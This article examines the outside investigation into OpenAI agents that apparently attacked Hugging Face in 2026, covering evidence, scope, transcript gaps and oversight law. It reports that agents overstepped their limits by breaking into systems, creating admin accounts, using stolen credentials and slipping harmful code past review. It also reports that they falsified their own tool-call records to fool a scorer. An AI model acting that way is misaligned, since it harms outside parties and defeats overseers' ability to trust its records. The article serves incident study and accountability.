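At first, incident responders want to shut down whatever the intruder used, while investigators want it left as it was. OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and reimaged the machines they knew the agents had compromised, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Reimaging replaces everything on a machine's disk, including its logs, so someone has to copy the disk first to keep them. OpenAI also preserved files that the agents had kept in an outside storage account, then removed them from public view. Those files later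 connected its agents to the attack.

The message board is weaker evidence because OpenAI copied it only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the computers that hosted it, so they could probably have edited or deleted old messages. METR thinks serious alteration is unlikely. It found no successful deletions in the transcripts it searched, but it had no transcripts from 19 July. Regular backups to a system that the agents couldn't reach would have let METR check whether messages had been changed.

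OpenAI also blocked access to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. METR couldn't query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The precaution was sensible, but it prevented METR from rerunning a task with one detail changed to find out what had led the agents to attack.

### Fixing the scope

OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which is close in practice because nearly all the transcripts METR read date from 7 July or later.

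OpenAI's own account shows how much falls outside those dates:

- On 12 May, an agent left a message asking other agents for a missing file.
- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.
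- On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. They took it offline and preserved its storage, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later.
- On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

The June and early July alerts fall within the formal dates, but the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. METR therefore didn't assess whether staff should have stopped the agents then. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

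OpenAI and METR also agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions in a proposal METR had published on 28 July, the day before the agreement, on how outsiders should investigate agents' behaviour after an incident.

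The agreement left out three other questions from that proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Those questions matter most for judging whether a similar incident could happen again.

### Collecting records from both sides

OpenAI supplied both of METR's main sources. METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to ask for each set of data. The first source was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million relevant entries, most of them fragments of files. METR pieced these together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. METR also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

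Hugging Face had its own evidence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported more than 17,000 recorded events. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a technical timeline that the company published later, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on an outside computer that the agents had used, then compared them with logs from its own platform.

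| | Records from OpenAI | Hugging Face's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Main contents | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | About 17,600 actions |
| Period | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July | 9 to 13 July |
| Strength as evidence | Shows the agents' reasoning and how they organised themselves | Includes logs from the servers that the agents attacked |
| Weakness as evidence | The company under examination supplied everything | Much of it comes from logs on a computer that the agents could use |

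Both sets of records show that the attack peaked on 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for that day, or 44% of the total, and METR's data show more messages that day than on any other. This agreement is good evidence for the outline of the attack, but it doesn't show that either record is complete.

OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered that they were investigating the same attack only by comparing their evidence. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two, a detail that Willison (2026) calls his favourite in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had also found an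 OpenAI server name and the same outside storage account in its own investigation. Investigators should therefore exchange credentials, server names and account names with the other parties early, even before anyone suspects a connection.

### The first 285 transcripts

At first, METR had far fewer transcripts. OpenAI supplied about 80 at the start of the first visit and about 200 more when METR asked for a broader set. OpenAI had found these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or of flaws the agents had exploited. A search like this mostly finds agents that behaved in ways the searcher already knows about.

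METR measured how much was missing from its transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. Because the sample was small, OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

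On 3 August, METR asked for a much broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to continue with what METR already had because assembling more would take too long. Four days later, METR submitted a draft warning that its transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI then collected a larger set and invited the team back. METR's measurement of how much was missing probably helped persuade OpenAI, since the warning would have been awkward to publish.

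The new set came from a simpler search, for any ExploitGym agent whose transcript mentioned the main message board between 7 and 13 July. It contained 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. With the larger set, METR discovered that agents had succeeded in altering some of the records in their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. METR could also match many messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which showed how the agents had divided up the work. One agent, for example, had sent hundreds of assignments to others. According to The Indian Express, METR's Ajeya Cotra said the team learned about major features of the agents' organisation only on its last day at OpenAI. A report published after the planned two days would have missed much of this.

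### Tracing 100 messages

METR then repeated its test on the full set. An AI reviewer tried to trace 100 random messages back to the exact action that had produced each one. It found the action for 93. For another six, it found the agent but not the action, and for one it found neither. (METR's detailed breakdown of the six adds up to seven, a small slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because the right agent's transcript can still have gaps. Both figures are approximate because they come from a sample of only 100 messages. From sampling error alone, the true share of traceable actions could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. If it is 93%, the transcripts lack the action behind roughly 4,400 of the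 board's about 63,000 ordinary messages.

Because the test starts from messages on one board, its sample also excludes any agent that took part without posting there. Agents also communicated in other places, including through files on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the shared service. METR found this plausible but didn't check it carefully.

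A stronger test would start from Hugging Face's platform logs. An investigator could pick 100 of the attackers' actions at random and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. That would reveal agents that never used the board, and OpenAI couldn't have influenced which actions were picked.

### Missing times and altered records

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times within the available time and computing budget. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the current time, such as in a reply from a website, and estimated the times of the actions in between. Where METR could test the method, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. But most of those tests came from stretches with many known times. Where there were few, estimates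 could be off by hours, and the worst was off by about nine.

METR identified the agent whose method of altering records first attracted wide attention, but three other agents seem to have succeeded earlier. METR can't tell whether the rest ignored those earlier successes or whether its own times are wrong. The logging formats discussed earlier all require a time on every entry, which would have spared METR much of this work.

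Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity. Some ended early, and others lost recent entries when an agent's working environment reset. By a separate estimate, these resets erased 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

The falsified records are more worrying. In at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%, agents had falsified part of the record of a tool call. Every case METR found was a small, obvious experiment. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive an automated scorer rather than a human investigator, because they wrongly believed a scorer would read their transcripts. METR found no case of an agent successfully changing an entry after it was written.

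The true share is probably somewhat higher than 7%, because METR knows its search missed some cases. METR also can't rule out that better falsifications escaped notice, although in that case it would have expected to find some attempts of intermediate quality. In the 44 earlier incidents METR had collected, no agent had erased evidence from its own transcript. After July, investigators can no longer assume that a transcript is accurate just because the developer hasn't touched it. They need to compare important tool calls with a log captured outside the agent's environment.

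### AI reviewers from the same family

Three people couldn't read all the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, the 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free.

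GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no evidence that its AI reviewers lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed if they had.

METR did find ordinary mistakes in the AI reviewers' work. One reviewer left a large amount of data out of a chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the plan. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, described the AI analysis as "very credulous".

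The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans depends heavily on these reviewers, so it is less well supported than the count of messages. METR's staff checked what they could, but the reviewers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and staff often had to rely on the reviewers' judgment.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model from another developer, on its own servers, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. METR also had trouble with safety filters until OpenAI switched them off for the investigation. A company under attack can't count on such help, particularly if the attacking agents belong to the company that runs the filters.

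Using a second developer's model doesn't guarantee accuracy. Dai and colleagues tested models from two vendors on altered records, and the models disagreed widely. Investigators could still have two unrelated models review the same random sample of transcripts, and then read for themselves the passages where the models disagree. This would take far less work than repeating the whole review.

### Publication on OpenAI's terms

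The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and could study the logs only there. METR received free computing but no fee. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, but it had agreed to let METR describe the general scope and terms of the work. METR published its report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. METR had not seen OpenAI's report in advance or verified it.

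OpenAI removed some details of how the main research model was trained and used, and of how often the agents' environments reset. It also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers cannot verify this statement, but it is more useful than no statement because METR's reputation would suffer if it proved false.

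Critics objected most strongly to the scope of the outside investigation. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said it covered only a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He considers the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. His criticism carries extra weight because Redwood took part in the investigation. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected commercial secrecy as an excuse, arguing that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have intellectual property to protect.

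The investigators defended the arrangement, pointing out that OpenAI had brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, shared more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, answered their questions and twice invited them back when the data turned out to be inadequate. They stood by their conclusions on the seven questions. OpenAI called the collaboration "an important precedent for the industry".

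METR also admitted that it had considered how its report might affect future access, since other developers might not invite anyone in if it treated OpenAI harshly. METR said this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but not its substantive claims. Any invited investigator seems to face the same pressure, which is a strong argument for having investigators who don't need an invitation.

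OpenAI (2026) announced in July that advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were also checking its understanding of the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, it retained these experts to assist its lawyers. Companies often do this because it can keep the experts' findings legally privileged, so outsiders probably won't see them.

### When access is compulsory

An international convention requires the country where a serious aviation accident happens to open an investigation, whose sole purpose is to prevent further accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. An airline must notify the board immediately and preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and records. The board can enter premises, copy documents and issue subpoenas.

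The manufacturer still has a role because its engineers understand the aircraft best. The board can admit the company as a party that supplies experts and may propose findings, but the board writes the analysis and decides the probable cause.

| | OpenAI investigation | US air accident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who opens it | OpenAI, by inviting METR | The NTSB |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI | The NTSB |
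| How investigators get records | By asking OpenAI | By demanding them, if necessary by subpoena |
| Who controls publication | OpenAI can redact anything not already public | The NTSB, within legal limits on releasing trade secrets and cockpit recordings |
| Who must make changes | Nobody | Nobody, but the aviation regulator must answer the NTSB's recommendations |

American law also bars the use of the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to obstruct an investigation. AI developers might cooperate more readily under a similar rule, as long as injured parties could still use the underlying records.

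An agency like this would work less smoothly for AI. A plane crash is hard to hide, whereas OpenAI didn't recognise its agents' attack for about a week. Aircraft also carry recorders built to a common standard, while agent logs vary between developers. The law would have to specify which incidents developers must report and which records they must keep. It would also need to cover near misses, such as the compromise OpenAI's staff found on 5 July. Otherwise, an investigator would arrive only after outsiders had been harmed.

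US lawmakers have proposed some of these powers in two bipartisan bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. According to The Indian Express, the bills would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Neither had become law by early September 2026. Suhas Subramanyam, a congressman who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, complained that companies still report such incidents voluntarily and wants reporting to be mandatory. A California law that took effect in January 2026 already requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain critical safety incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone.

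Until a broader law passes, police and courts are the main way to obtain records that a developer won't hand over. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement agencies, which can seek warrants. California's suit against OpenAI could also force the company to hand over records and its employees to answer questions under oath. But the state sued only in November 2026, and large civil cases often take years. OpenAI would have to produce its records of the attack only if they were relevant to the state's claims, and the two sides could settle before any of the evidence became public.
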